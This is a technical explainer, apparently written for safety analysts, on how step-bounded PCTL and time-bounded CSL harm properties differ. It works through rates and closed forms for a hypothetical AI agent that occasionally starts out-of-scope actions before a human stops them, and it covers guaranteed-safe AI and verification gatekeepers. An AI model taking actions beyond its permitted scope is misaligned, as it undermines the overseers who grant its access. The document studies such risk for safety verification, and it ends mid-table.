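# Step-bounded and time-bounded probabilities of AI harm: bounded until in PCTL and CSL

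## What do a step horizon and a time horizon measure?

A harm property requires that the probability of a system reaching a harmful state within some limit, called the horizon, be no more than a threshold p. Engineers check such properties by probabilistic model checking. Kwiatkowska and Parker's *Advances in Probabilistic Model Checking* describes this as an automatic procedure for establishing whether a property holds in a probabilistic model. The analyst supplies the model and writes the property as a formula, and the software computes the probability and compares it with the threshold. The formula can be written in probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), where the horizon is a number of steps, or in continuous stochastic logic (CSL), where it is a length of real time.

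Suppose a developer promises that, for a certain AI agent, harm has probability at most p within 1,000 actions, or instead promises the same bound within 24 hours. Although the two promises sound alike, either can hold while the other fails, because actions don't convert to hours at a fixed rate.

Let p be 0.1 per cent, and suppose each of an agent's actions has a one in a million chance of doing harm, independently of the others. The probability of harm over 1,000 actions is just under 0.1 per cent, so the promise about actions holds. But if the agent takes 100,000 actions a day, the probability of harm within 24 hours is about 9.5 per cent, which is far above the threshold. Suppose a second agent takes only ten actions a day, each with a one in 100,000 chance of harm. Its probability of harm within 24 hours is about 0.01 per cent, which is below the threshold. Over 1,000 actions, which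 take it 100 days, the probability is about 1 per cent, or about ten times the threshold.

Deriving either promise from the other requires a bound on the agent's speed. The promise about actions implies the promise about hours if the agent can never take more than 1,000 actions in the 24 hours and harm comes only at the moment of an action. The reverse implication requires that the agent always take at least 1,000 actions in the 24 hours. A developer can enforce a maximum speed with a rate limiter, but a minimum speed is much harder to guarantee because an agent takes no actions while it waits for instructions.

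### Models that count steps

A state describes the whole system at one moment, in as much detail as the modeller chooses. For example, "three jobs in the queue" is a state of a printer. A label is a word that the modeller attaches to one or more states so that formulas can refer to them. If the queue holds at most three jobs, the state with three jobs might have the label "full".

A discrete-time Markov chain (DTMC) consists of states, a starting state, labels and a table of probabilities. Each row of the table gives the probabilities of moving from one state to each of the states at the next step, and these sum to one. For example, a program that waits for an unreliable server could have the states "waiting" and "answered". At each step spent in "waiting", it moves to "answered" with probability 0.9 and stays in "waiting" with probability 0.1. The probabilities for the next step depend only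 on the current state, not on how the system got there.

Whether a step horizon measures time depends on what a step represents. Kwiatkowska and Parker write that a DTMC has "no notion of real time", though a modeller can add a variable to the state that counts transitions. PRISM's *Continuous-time Markov chains* (2010), course slides for a widely used model checker, distinguishes two readings. A step may be an accurate unit of time, such as a clock tick in an embedded device, or the model may be time-abstract, with no information about how long a transition takes. If a tick lasts one millisecond, 1,000 steps are one second, and the step horizon is also a time horizon. In a time-abstract model of an AI agent, 1,000 steps are perhaps 1,000 tokens or tool calls, with no defined duration. Both models can have the same table of probabilities, so the modeller has to tell the reader which reading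 applies.

A Markov decision process (MDP) extends a DTMC by giving each state one or more actions, each with its own probabilities for the next state. For example, an agent that has found a password might use it or ask a human first, with a different chance of harm after each. Kwiatkowska and Parker write that these choices can represent an environment whose probabilities are unknown, the order in which parallel components act, or the decisions of a controller. An MDP has no single probability of harm until some rule determines how the choices are made.

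### Models that run on a clock

A continuous-time Markov chain (CTMC) replaces per-step probabilities with rates, and a move can happen at any instant. A rate is a number of events per unit of time. In a job queue example from the PRISM lectures, jobs arrive at rate 3/2, so the average gap between arrivals is 2/3 of a time unit.

The waiting time for an event with rate λ is exponentially distributed with mean 1/λ, so the probability that the event has happened by time t is 1 − e^(−λt). If the queue starts empty, it receives its first job within two time units with probability 1 − e^(−3), or about 0.95. The exponential distribution is the only continuous distribution that is memoryless, meaning that the time already spent waiting does not affect the distribution of the time remaining. This property lets the modeller describe a CTMC by its current state without recording how long the system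 has been there.

Several moves are often possible from one state, and the one that happens first decides the next state. With one job in the queue, either a new job arrives (rate 3/2) or the current job finishes (rate 3). The sum of these rates, 4.5, is the exit rate of the state, and its inverse is the mean time the system spends there on each visit. The probability that a move happens first is its rate divided by the exit rate, so the current job finishes before a new one arrives with probability 2/3. A state with exit rate zero is called absorbing, because the system never leaves it.

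Discarding the waiting times of a CTMC and keeping only the sequence of states gives a DTMC, called the embedded chain. The CTMC describes both the number of moves and the time they take. It cannot be recovered from the embedded chain alone, because the same chain is compatible with moves at any speed.

The PRISM lecturers consider the exponential distribution adequate for modelling many real phenomena, such as the failure of machine components and the gaps between telephone calls. They add that it is the maximum-entropy distribution when only the mean is known, which means, roughly, that it assumes the least beyond that mean. Where it fits badly, combinations of exponential stages can approximate other distributions arbitrarily closely, but they add states to the model.

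### Until, eventually and the threshold

The formulas describe paths, which are possible histories of the system. "A until B" is true of a path if B becomes true at some point and A is true at every point before that. For example, "the door stays locked until the guard arrives" is true only if the guard arrives. "Eventually B", written F B, is the special case in which A is a condition that is always true, so the path only has to reach B. An example is "the guard eventually arrives, whether or not the door stays locked".

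A probability threshold turns a statement about paths into a statement about a state. In Kwiatkowska and Parker's example, a chain has six states, some labelled a or b, and a formula requires the probability of reaching a state labelled b without first passing through one labelled a to be greater than 0.8. The formula is false in the starting state, where the probability is exactly 0.8, and true in another state, where it is 8/9.

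Neither operator contains a limit yet. Bounded until adds one: B must become true within the horizon. A harm property is a threshold on the bounded form of "eventually harm", and the two promises about the AI agent become

- P≤p [ F≤1000 harm ], in PCTL, with the horizon in steps;
- P≤p [ F[0,24] harm ], in CSL, with the horizon in hours.

Engineers already use the timed form for ordinary purposes. In one of the PRISM lecturers' examples, the probability that a workstation cluster's quality of service drops below a minimum within 10 hours must be less than 0.05. Replacing "below minimum" with "harm" turns this into a harm property, apart from the strict inequality.

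### An agent that sometimes oversteps

A small example makes it possible to compare the two horizons number by number. An AI agent works on a company's systems and is in one of three states. It is *operating* when it does what it should. It is *exposed* when an action outside its permitted scope is under way and nobody has yet stopped it. *Harm* is absorbing. The agent starts in operating, the horizon is 24 hours, and the rates, which are illustrative and describe no measured system, are these:

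| Move | Rate per hour | Event |
|---|---|---|
| operating to exposed | 0.02 | the agent begins an out-of-scope action |
| exposed to operating | 5.94 | a human stops the action |
| exposed to harm | 0.06 | the action does its damage first |

The operating state has an exit rate of 0.02 per hour, so the agent works for 50 hours on average before it oversteps. The exposed state has an exit rate of 5.94 + 0.06 = 6 per hour, so an exposure lasts ten minutes on average, and the human acts first with probability 5.94/6 = 0.99.

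The assumption about the human's response time looks weakest. Because the exponential distribution is memoryless, an overseer who has missed an alert for half an hour is as likely to respond in the next minute as one who has just received it. This is implausible if the overseer is asleep. The model gives only about a 5 per cent chance that an exposure lasts longer than half an hour, but on a real night shift the chance could be much higher. Splitting the exposed state into stages (alert sent, alert read, action stopped) could make the delay more realistic, but three states keep the arithmetic easy to check.

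Until and eventually give very different probabilities when the agent starts in exposed. The probability of "exposed until harm", meaning that harm occurs before anyone intervenes, is 0.06/6, or 1 per cent. The probability of "eventually harm" is 100 per cent, because a human who stops the action only returns the agent to operating, from where it oversteps again, with a 1 per cent chance of harm each time. On average, harm takes 100 exposures, each preceded by 50 hours of normal work, or about 209 days in total. Without a horizon, the harm property is false for every threshold below one, and it would still be false if the human were a thousand times quicker. This is a good reason to distrust any bound on the probability of harm that has no horizon, at least for a system that runs indefinitely and can always overstep again.

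The probability of harm within a horizon depends on whether the horizon is measured in transitions or hours. Within two transitions it is exactly 1 per cent, because the agent must first become exposed and then lose the race. Within 24 hours the expected number of exposures is at most 0.02 × 24 = 0.48, and one in a hundred exposures ends in harm, so the probability is slightly under half a per cent. If p is half a per cent, the agent therefore satisfies the 24-hour property but violates the two-step property. Multiplying all the rates by ten, including the human's, leaves the two-step probability at 1 per cent but raises the 24-hour probability to nearly 5 per cent.

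### Mixed units in guaranteed-safe AI

Interest in harm properties for AI comes largely from a research programme called guaranteed-safe AI. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) describes its three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, and a safety specification describes mathematically which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable guarantee that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. In the running example, the three states and their rates are the world model, the harm property is the specification, and the program that computes the probability of harm is the verifier. The guarantee can be no better than the world model, which is why the sleeping overseer matters.

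Dalrymple and colleagues name PCTL as a possible specification language, and much else in their paper fits a step model. In their formal definition, a world model takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over the next state and observation. The set, used where an MDP would have a single distribution, allows for uncertainty that nobody can put a probability on. The definition has no clock, although a modeller could add one to the state.

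They also use a step horizon explicitly, in a footnote about errors in the world model. Suppose the specification covers n steps and the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. If a policy provably meets the specification in the model, they argue, one should believe that it does so in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. This bound depends heavily on the length of a step. If ε is one in a million and the deployment lasts 24 hours, one step a minute makes n 1,440 and the bound about 99.9 per cent. With one step a second, n is 86,400 and the bound falls to about 92 per cent, which allows a probability of harm of up to about 8 per cent, far above a threshold of 0.1 per cent. A model may well err less often per step when its steps are shorter, but then ε depends on the length of the step, and somebody has to measure it again whenever that length changes.

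The same paper uses different units when it discusses what society should demand of developers. It proposes that society could mandate a level of safety in terms of the frequency per year of adverse events of given magnitudes, called a societal risk curve. For comparison, it measures bridge safety in collapses per decade and autonomous vehicle safety in failures per million miles. These units are all sensible for their purposes, but none of them is a number of steps.

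A frequency also differs from a probability within a horizon. If someone restarted the agent of the running example after each harm, it would cause about 1.7 harms a year. A probability cannot exceed 1, and the same agent's daily probability of harm is below half a per cent, which sounds more acceptable. If a regulator sets a yearly frequency and a developer proves a bound for n steps, comparing them requires converting the frequency to a probability and years to steps.

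Dalrymple and colleagues suggest deploying an AI system for a finite period, after which it shuts down or moves to a safe mode unless the verifier has approved it for another period. The length of that period is a natural choice for a horizon in hours, and a shorter period makes verification easier. The 24 hours of the running example could be such a period, though the yearly risk would still build up over 365 renewals.

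The uncertainty about units recurs in the Safeguarded AI programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), the best-known attempt to put the idea into practice. The programme's original thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), gives a sample specification that requires a probability below one in 10,000 that the AI controller harms someone who would have escaped harm had the AI done nothing. The formula contains no horizon, so any horizon must be in the world model or the definition of harm. The thesis later gives a general form for the properties of interest that does include times: given condition A at time t0, the probability of condition B at time t1 must lie within a certain range. This still differs from bounded until, because B must be true at t1 itself, not just at some moment up to t1. The two are equivalent when the harm state is absorbing, but not when someone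 can repair the harm before t1.

ARIA has since cancelled the machine-learning part of the programme and moved its £18 million towards tools for modelling and verification. In the ARIA interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that frontier models had improved faster than he expected, and that he no longer saw much value in paying a dedicated team to develop capabilities likely to arrive anyway. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, version 2.0 of the thesis (May 2026), adds that timely international agreement on a "gatekeeper", a verification step that every powerful AI would have to pass before deployment, has become less likely. The initial focus for applications is now cybersecurity.

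Ammann still wants specifications written as probabilistic temporal-logic claims and counterfactual queries, and gives the example of an upper bound on the probability of a harmful outcome, but still gives no horizon or unit for the bound. The omission is understandable in a document meant to cover many kinds of system, but the applications Ammann lists will require choosing a horizon and a unit. They include real-time scheduling with bounds on worst-case execution time, which can't be specified without a clock.

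## How is the probability of harm within a number of steps defined and computed?

Hans Hansson and Bengt Jonsson developed PCTL in the early 1990s to state how promptly and reliably a system responds. Their motivating example is the requirement that, after a request, a system has at least a 98 per cent probability of providing the service within two seconds. Their models are DTMCs, which have no clock, so they stipulated that each transition takes one time unit. If the unit is a tenth of a second, "within two seconds" becomes "within 20 transitions".

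Hansson and Jonsson designed PCTL for soft deadlines, which a system can sometimes miss without disaster. The same calculation works for harm, but extra steps have the opposite effect on whether the property holds. They make a deadline easier to meet, because it sets a minimum probability for something good, and a harm property harder to satisfy, because it sets a maximum probability for something bad. An analyst who doesn't know how many transitions fit into two seconds should therefore guess low for a deadline and high for harm.

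Harm properties also leave less room for error. An error of 0.001 hardly affects a guarantee of 98 per cent, but it is as large as the whole threshold when p is 0.1 per cent. A system that satisfies a harm property can also still do harm. A small chance of failure is acceptable when the failure is late service, but perhaps not when it is a catastrophe. Setting p to zero would rule out harm, at least in the model. The checker then only needs to test whether any path leads to harm within the horizon, regardless of how small its probability is. The three-state agent fails this test for every horizon of two steps or more.

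### What a formula can express

PCTL has state formulas, which are true or false in a state, and path formulas, which are true or false of a path. Katoen (2007), in *Probabilistic Computation Tree Logic*, a lecture from a model-checking course, gives a grammar that amounts to this:

- state formulas: true, a, Φ ∧ Ψ, ¬Φ, P_J(φ)
- path formulas: X Φ, Φ U Ψ, Φ U≤k Ψ

Here a is a label, Φ and Ψ are state formulas, φ is a path formula, ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not", and X means "at the next step". J is an interval of probabilities. The formula P_J(φ) is true in a state if the probability that a path from that state satisfies φ lies in J. For a harm property, J runs from 0 to p.

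The last path formula is bounded until. A path s₀, s₁, s₂, … satisfies Φ U≤k Ψ if Ψ is true in some state s_j with 0 ≤ j ≤ k, and Φ is true in every state before s_j. Because j can be 0, a system that starts in a harm state has reached harm within any horizon, even one of zero steps. The bound k counts transitions, so a horizon of 24 steps covers 25 states.

The formula F≤k harm abbreviates "true U≤k harm". Requiring its probability to be at most p is the same as requiring the system to avoid harm for k steps with probability at least 1 − p.

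The left-hand side of until matters when something can end the danger. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents built from large language models (LLMs), suggests requiring that the probability of an agent accessing data without first authenticating be less than 0.01. In PCTL this is P<0.01 [ ¬authenticated U access ], and replacing U with U≤50 would limit it to the first 50 steps. Nothing the agent does after authenticating counts toward this probability, so covering later misuse of the data would require a separate property.

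Because P_J(φ) is a state formula, it can appear inside another formula. One of Katoen's examples requires that, with probability at least 0.92, the system reaches a goal within 137 steps without passing through an illegal state and then almost surely remains in the goal for the next 31 steps. Nesting could also provide an early warning of harm. The formula P≤0.05 [ F≤24 P≥0.01 [ F≤1 harm ] ] limits to 0.05 the probability of reaching, within 24 steps, a state from which the probability of harm within one step is at least 0.01. The running example violates this limit because the agent's first transition always leads to exposed, which is such a state.

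### Working backwards from harm

Let x_k(s) be the probability that a path from state s satisfies Φ U≤k Ψ. Katoen credits Hansson and Jonsson with a recurrence that computes it:

- x_k(s) = 1 if Ψ is true in s;
- x_k(s) = 0 if Ψ is false in s and either Φ is also false or k = 0;
- otherwise, x_k(s) = Σ P(s, s′) · x_{k−1}(s′), summed over all states s′.

P(s, s′) is the probability of moving from s to s′ in one step. The first line covers goal states, which for a harm property are the harm states. The second covers failed states, where the condition on the left of until no longer holds, and paths that have run out of steps. In every other case, the system takes one step, and the value is the average of the next states' values with one fewer step remaining, weighted by the probability of moving to each state. In an MDP, the worst-case version takes the maximum of this average over the available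 actions.

For "exposed until harm", operating is a failed state because it is neither exposed nor harm. From the exposed state, the recurrence gives 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01 for every horizon of at least one step. "Eventually harm" has no failed states, so the calculation also includes harm that occurs after the agent returns to operating and oversteps again.

The recurrence also has a matrix form. Katoen makes all goal states and failed states absorbing, which gives a new matrix P′ of transition probabilities. The starting vector x₀ has a 1 for each goal state and a 0 for every other state. Multiplying it by P′ k times gives the probabilities for a bound of k steps from all starting states at once: x_k = (P′)^k · x₀.

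Making the goal states absorbing ensures that the probability of being in a goal state at step k equals the probability of having reached one by step k. In the embedded chain of the running example, the agent is in the exposed state with probability 1 after one step, 0 after two and 0.99 after three, but the probability that it has been there at some point is 1 from the first step onwards. If exposed were the goal and the analyst did not make it absorbing, the calculation for two steps would return 0 instead of 1.

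### The running example over 24 steps

In the embedded chain, harm is already absorbing, so P′ is the chain's own table:

| From | To operating | To exposed | To harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| operating | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| exposed | 0.99 | 0 | 0.01 |
| harm | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The recurrence starts from 0 for operating and exposed and 1 for harm. At each further step, operating takes over the previous value of exposed, while exposed takes 0.99 times the previous value of operating plus 0.01:

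| Steps | Harm, starting from operating | Harm, starting from exposed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.0199 |
| 4 | 0.0199 | 0.0199 |
| 24 | 0.1136 | 0.1136 |

The last row can also be calculated more directly. An agent that starts in operating becomes exposed on every odd-numbered step, unless harm has already occurred, and on the next step either the human or the damage comes first. The agent can therefore be exposed up to 12 times in 24 steps. It avoids harm only if the human comes first all 12 times, which has probability 0.99^12, or about 0.886. The probability of harm within 24 steps is 1 − 0.99^12, or about 0.114, so the agent violates a harm property with a threshold of 10 per cent but satisfies one with a threshold of 12 per cent.

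This calculation uses the human's 99 per cent chance of acting first but no durations, so the 50 hours of normal work before an exposure and the ten minutes that an exposure lasts do not affect the result. At the agent's original rates, 24 transitions take about 25 days on average if no harm occurs, which is why the probability of harm within 24 steps, 0.114, is so much larger than the probability within 24 hours, just under half a per cent. The step-bounded probability also depends on how the modeller divides up the agent's behaviour, since splitting the exposed state into several stages would use up more of the 24 steps on each exposure.

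The two numbers are easy to confuse because the same formula can express both. As PRISM's *The P operator* explains, an upper bound such as "<=24" counts transitions in a DTMC or an MDP, but limits the elapsed time in a CTMC. An analyst who changes the type of model without changing the formula therefore computes a different probability. For example, F<=24 harm gives 0.114 on the embedded chain and less than 0.005 on the original CTMC with rates per hour.

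### The cost of a longer horizon

Each multiplication by P′ uses every transition once, so the work is proportional to the number of transitions times k. The running example has four nonzero entries in its table, so 24 steps take 96 scalar multiplications. For a whole formula, Katoen gives a bound on the computation time that is polynomial in the size of the chain and proportional to both the formula's length and its largest step horizon.

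Repeated squaring needs fewer rounds than advancing one step at a time. Squaring P′ gives the table for two steps, and each further squaring doubles the number of steps, so 20 squarings cover about a million. But most entries in the table of a large model are zero, and squaring tends to fill them in. A model with a million states and ten transitions from each has ten million nonzero entries, whereas a power of its table could have up to a trillion. Advancing one step at a time is therefore usually more practical for models of that size.

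Another way to reduce the computation is to shrink the model first. Katoen's example is the dice game craps. Some first throws win or lose at once. After any other first throw, the player keeps rolling until the same total (the "point") comes up again, which wins, or a 7 comes up, which loses. Points of 4 and 10 have the same probabilities of winning, losing and rolling again, so one state can represent both. The same holds for 5 and 9, and for 6 and 8, which reduces the model from nine states to six. States that can be merged this way are called bisimilar. They satisfy the same PCTL formulas, so merging them preserves every step-bounded probability.

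When the model describes text, the number of states is likely to be a bigger obstacle than the horizon. If a state records all the text so far and a language model can choose among 50,000 tokens at each step, there are 2.5 billion possible texts after two steps. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025), which applies PCTL to text generation, notes that a checker can work "on the fly", without constructing and exploring the whole DTMC. This helps only if the answer doesn't depend on the unexplored part, or if the analyst can bound the harm that part might contain.

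### When a horizon is needed

The probability of harm within k steps never falls as k grows. Any path that reaches harm within 24 steps has also reached it within 25, so a longer horizon can only add harmful paths. A proof that the probability stays within a limit for 1,000 steps also covers every shorter horizon, and a violation of that limit at 24 steps is still a violation at every longer horizon. The probability can also stay level, as it does in every second row of the running example when the agent starts in the operating state.

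Katoen's *Modeling and Verification of Probabilistic Systems* describes the set of paths that satisfy an unbounded until as the union, over all horizons, of the sets that satisfy the bounded versions. The bounded probability therefore rises towards the unbounded one as the horizon grows. In the running example, it is about 0.39 after 100 steps and 0.993 after 1,000, and the limit is 1.

Solving a system of linear equations also gives the limit directly, without the step-by-step recurrence. If x is the probability of eventual harm from the operating state and y is the probability from the exposed state, then x = y and y = 0.99x + 0.01, so both are 1. If the 0.01 were changed to one in a billion, and the 0.99 adjusted to match, both would still be 1, but the probability of harm within 24 steps would fall from 11.4 per cent to about 12 in a billion.

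Unbounded until is more informative when the process can end safely. A craps player loses within one throw with probability 1/9 and within two with probability 2/9, but the probability of ever losing is only about 0.507, because a player who has won stops rolling. The authentication property is similar, because authentication ends the danger the formula describes.

If text generation can end in a harmless absorbing state, the probability of eventual harm can be below 1 and can usefully differ between language models. The unbounded operator is therefore a reasonable choice for a single answer from a language model, provided that the answer ends. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (2026), which measures how likely language models are to reach harmful outputs, uses "eventually" without a step bound. The running example has no harmless absorbing state, so an agent like it needs a horizon even if each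 of its answers doesn't.

Research on LLM agents has made little use of these methods so far. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* reviews only one study that addresses probabilistic safety, ProbGuard. It combines DTMCs with "probably approximately correct" bounds, which limit the error of a learned model at a stated level of confidence. None of the reviewed studies applies PRISM-style checking of PCTL formulas to the plans of LLM agents. The survey does mention AgentGuard, a system outside its selection, which learns an MDP of an agent's behaviour and checks it while the agent runs.

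According to the survey, it is feasible to learn a DTMC from records of an agent's actions and check PCTL properties against it. This would give the probability of harm within a given number of recorded actions. An ordinary DTMC would keep only the order of the actions, even if the records included the time of each one.

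## How is the probability of harm within a stretch of time defined and computed?

*Verifying Continuous Time Markov Chains* (Aziz, Sanwal and colleagues, 1996) introduced CSL by adapting PCTL to systems that can change state at any moment. In the paper's worked example, a formula requires a probability greater than 0.03 that the output of a small chain stays at a until it becomes b, within four seconds. Solving an integral gives a probability below 1/45, or about 0.022, so the formula is false.

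The original logic only has thresholds of the form "greater than c", so an upper bound on the probability of harm has to be written as a negation, such as "it is not the case that the probability of harm within 24 hours is greater than p". The logic also allows chains of untils, each with its own time interval. For the three-state agent, "operating U[0,24] exposed U[0,24] harm" is true of a path if the agent's first overstep ends in harm and both events happen within 24 hours of the start. The probability of this is about 0.0038, while the probability of any harm within 24 hours, derived below, is about 0.0047, so roughly a fifth of the risk comes from later oversteps.

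The main result of Aziz and colleagues is that a procedure can decide whether any such formula is true. Numerical calculation alone is not enough, because if the probability exactly equaled the threshold, no finite number of digits would settle the question. They show that, when the rates and times are rational, the probability is a finite sum of terms η·e^δ, where η and δ are algebraic numbers (roots of polynomials with rational coefficients). By the Lindemann–Weierstrass theorem, such a sum cannot equal a rational threshold unless it reduces to a single algebraic number, which a program can compare with the threshold exactly. Otherwise the probability is strictly above or below the threshold, and computing enough digits determines which.

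For the three-state agent, "at most p" and "less than p" are therefore equivalent over a 24-hour horizon for any rational p. Over a horizon of two transitions, they differ when p is 1 per cent, because the probability of harm is exactly 1 per cent.

Aziz and colleagues expected practical checkers to use conventional numerical methods. *Model-Checking Algorithms for Continuous-Time Markov Chains* (Baier, Haverkort, Hermanns and Katoen, 2003) extended the logic and gave approximate algorithms for it. The extended logic has a steady-state operator, which puts a threshold on the long-run probability of being in certain states. In the running example, this operator is as uninformative as "eventually harm" without a horizon, because the long-run probability of being in the harm state is 1.

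### Timed paths and the meaning of until

A path through a CTMC records the order of the states and how long the system stays in each. One path of the three-state agent begins with 10 hours in operating, then 0.1 hours in exposed, then 20 hours in operating. The notation σ@t stands for the state that path σ occupies at time t. On this path, σ@10.05 is exposed and σ@24 is operating.

CSL keeps the state formulas of PCTL, including the threshold P_J(φ), and adds the steady-state operator. The main change is to until, which now takes an interval of real time:

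- A path σ satisfies Φ U[t₁,t₂] Ψ if there is a time x between t₁ and t₂ such that Ψ is true in σ@x and Φ is true in σ@y for every y < x.

For a harm property, Φ is always true, Ψ is harm and the interval is [0, t]. The interval uses the same time unit as the rates. If a modeller converts the rates from per hour to per minute but leaves the interval at [0, 24], the horizon changes from 24 hours to 24 minutes.

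Time bounds also apply to a single race between two moves. In PCTL, "exposed until harm" has probability 0.01 from the exposed state for every horizon of at least one step. In CSL, its probability within t hours is 0.01 × (1 − e^(−6t)), because neither move may have happened by then. This is about 0.0063 for ten minutes and 0.00998 for an hour.

### From an integral equation to the state at time t

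The recurrence for PCTL takes one step and averages over the next state. In continuous time, the calculation also has to average over the moment at which the system moves. Let x(s, t) be the probability that a path from state s satisfies Φ U[0,t] Ψ. As before, this is 1 if s is a goal state and 0 if s is a failed state. In every other state,

x(s, t) = ∫₀ᵗ E(s) e^(−E(s)u) · Σ P(s, s′) · x(s′, t − u) du.

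Here E(s) is the exit rate of s, and u is the time at which the system leaves it. The factor E(s) e^(−E(s)u) is the probability density of leaving at time u, and P(s, s′) is the probability, from the embedded chain, that the next state is s′. After the move, t − u remains of the horizon. For the three-state agent, with O(t) for the probability of harm from operating and X(t) for the probability from exposed, the equations are

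- O(t) = ∫₀ᵗ 0.02 e^(−0.02u) · X(t − u) du
- X(t) = ∫₀ᵗ 6 e^(−6u) · (0.99 · O(t − u) + 0.01) du

The step recurrence ends after k rounds, when no steps remain, but expanding these equations never reaches a last round, because the first move can come arbitrarily soon and leave almost all of the time remaining. The value for 24 hours depends on the values for every shorter time. Early CSL algorithms solved such equations by numerical integration.

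Baier and others later found a simpler method. *Faster and Symbolic CTMC Model Checking* (Katoen, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2001) describes it alongside its PCTL counterpart. The analyst makes all goal states and failed states absorbing by setting the rates out of them to zero. The probability of satisfying Φ U[0,t] Ψ is then the probability that the modified chain is in a goal state at time t. The method is correct for the same reason as in PCTL.

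Calculating the probability that a chain is in each state at a given time is called transient analysis, and numerical analysts had efficient methods for it long before CSL. As in the step-bounded case, leaving out the modification can give a very different answer. The probability that the three-state agent becomes exposed within 24 hours is 1 − e^(−0.48), or about 38 per cent, but the probability that it is exposed at exactly 24 hours is 0.33 per cent.

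### The running example in closed form

In the three-state agent, harm is already absorbing and "eventually harm" has no failed states, so no modification is necessary. Let u(t) be the probability that the agent is operating at time t, and v(t) the probability that it is exposed. Each changes at the rate at which probability flows in minus the rate at which it flows out:

- u′(t) = −0.02 u(t) + 5.94 v(t)
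- v′(t) = 0.02 u(t) − 6 v(t)

The solutions are combinations of two decaying exponentials, e^(−r₁t) and e^(−r₂t), where r₁ and r₂ are the roots of r² − 6.02r + 0.0012 = 0. In this equation, 6.02 is the sum of the two exit rates, and 0.0012 is the rate of overstepping times the rate of damage, 0.02 × 0.06. The roots are r₁ ≈ 0.00019934 and r₂ ≈ 6.0198 per hour.

Survival, S(t) = u(t) + v(t), is the probability that no harm has occurred by time t. It equals 1 at the start. Its slope there is 0, because the agent starts in operating and cannot do harm before it becomes exposed. These two conditions determine the formula:

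S(t) = (r₂ e^(−r₁t) − r₁ e^(−r₂t)) / (r₂ − r₁).

After 24 hours the second exponential is negligible and S(24) ≈ 0.99526, so the probability of harm within that time is about 0.00474.

The two roots describe the agent on two timescales. The term with r₂ dies away within about an hour and reflects the agent's safe start. After that, survival falls by about 0.02 per cent an hour, which is r₁. Other horizons, and a start in the exposed state, give these probabilities of harm:

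| Horizon | Starting from operating | Starting from exposed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 0.0000123 | 0.0063 |
| 1 hour | 0.000166 | 0.0101 |
| 24 hours | 0.00474 | 0.0147 |
| 1 week | 0.0329 | 0.0425 |
| 1 year | 0.826 | 0.827 |

If the agent starts in the operating state, the probability of harm over very short horizons grows roughly with the square of the time, since the agent must both overstep and do damage before the horizon ends. Over longer horizons it grows almost in proportion to time, then slows once much of the probability has reached the harm state. If the agent starts exposed, there is a 1 per cent chance that this initial exposure ends in harm, which accounts for most of the gap between the columns at 24 hours.

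The formula can also be solved for the horizon. If p is 0.1 per cent, the agent satisfies the harm property for horizons up to about 5.2 hours. A developer could keep the probability of harm in each deployment period within that threshold by limiting the period to five hours.

The value for 24 hours is far below the 0.114 for 24 transitions of the embedded chain because the agent makes few transitions in a day. With probability e^(−0.48), or about 62 per cent, it makes none in 24 hours. Completing 24 transitions would take 12 exposures, and the probability of that many in one day is less than one in a trillion. On average the agent spends 4.7 minutes of the day exposed before any harm occurs. Multiplying that time, in hours, by the damage rate of 0.06 per hour gives 0.00474 again.

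### Intervals that start after zero

A harm property normally covers the whole period from the start, but an analyst may want to know the risk in only part of it, such as a night shift that takes up the second 12 hours of the day. The formula F[12,24] harm also includes harm done before the shift. An agent that did harm at hour 3 is still in the harm state at hour 12, so its path satisfies the formula. The probability is therefore 0.00474, the same as for the full day.

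The correct path formula is ¬harm U[12,24] harm, which requires the agent to avoid harm until some moment in the night shift. The calculation has two phases:

1. Up to hour 12, only the left side of until matters. The analyst makes every state that violates it absorbing, computes the distribution at hour 12 and discards the paths that have failed. The agent is then operating with probability 0.9943 and exposed with probability 0.0033. The remaining 0.0024 is harm that came too early to count.
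2. From hour 12, the remaining problem is an ordinary until with the interval [0,12]. The probability of harm within 12 hours is 0.00236 from operating and 0.0123 from exposed.

Weighting the second-phase values by the first-phase probabilities gives 0.9943 × 0.00236 + 0.0033 × 0.0123, or about 0.00238, which matches S(12) − S(24). The night shift is slightly riskier than the day shift (0.00236) only because the agent may already be exposed when the night begins. The rates in this model are constant, so representing an overseer who is less alert at night would require a different model for the second phase.

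Aziz and colleagues extend the same method to chained untils, using a transition matrix for each stretch of time and a filter between stretches that keeps only the permitted states. When the intervals overlap, they divide time at the endpoints, list the possible orders of events and add the probabilities of these separate cases.

### Rewriting a continuous-time chain as steps

Few models have a closed form as short as the one above. The usual numerical method, uniformization, turns the CTMC into a DTMC and reuses the step-bounded calculation. It starts from the rate matrix Q, whose off-diagonal entries are the rates of moving between states and whose diagonal entries are minus each state's exit rate. The chain's distribution at time t is its starting distribution multiplied by e^(Qt). The exponential of a matrix M is the series I + M + M²/2! + M³/3! + …, where I is the identity matrix.

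Summing this series directly is risky because Q has both positive and negative entries. For the three-state agent over 24 hours, some terms reach about 10^61 and have to cancel to leave probabilities no larger than 1. Double-precision arithmetic stores numbers to about 16 digits, so rounding errors in such sums can be enormous (Sherlock, 2018, *Direct statistical inference for finite Markov jump processes via the matrix exponential*).

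Uniformization removes the negative entries. Choose a rate q at least as large as every exit rate and define P = I + Q/q. Every entry of P is between 0 and 1 and every row sums to 1, so P is the table of a DTMC, the uniformized chain. Rearranging gives Q = q(P − I), and therefore

e^(Qt) = e^(qtP − qtI) = e^(−qt) · e^(qtP) = Σ e^(−qt) (qt)^k / k! · P^k, summed over k = 0, 1, 2, …

The second equality holds because the identity matrix commutes with P. The factor e^(−qt) (qt)^k / k! is the Poisson probability of exactly k events in time t when events arrive independently at the constant rate q. Sherlock, who uses the method for models of epidemics and population genetics, interprets the sum as a mixture in which the discrete chain runs for a Poisson-distributed number of steps.

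For the three-state agent, the largest exit rate is 6 per hour. With q = 6, the uniformized chain is:

| From | To operating | To exposed | To harm |
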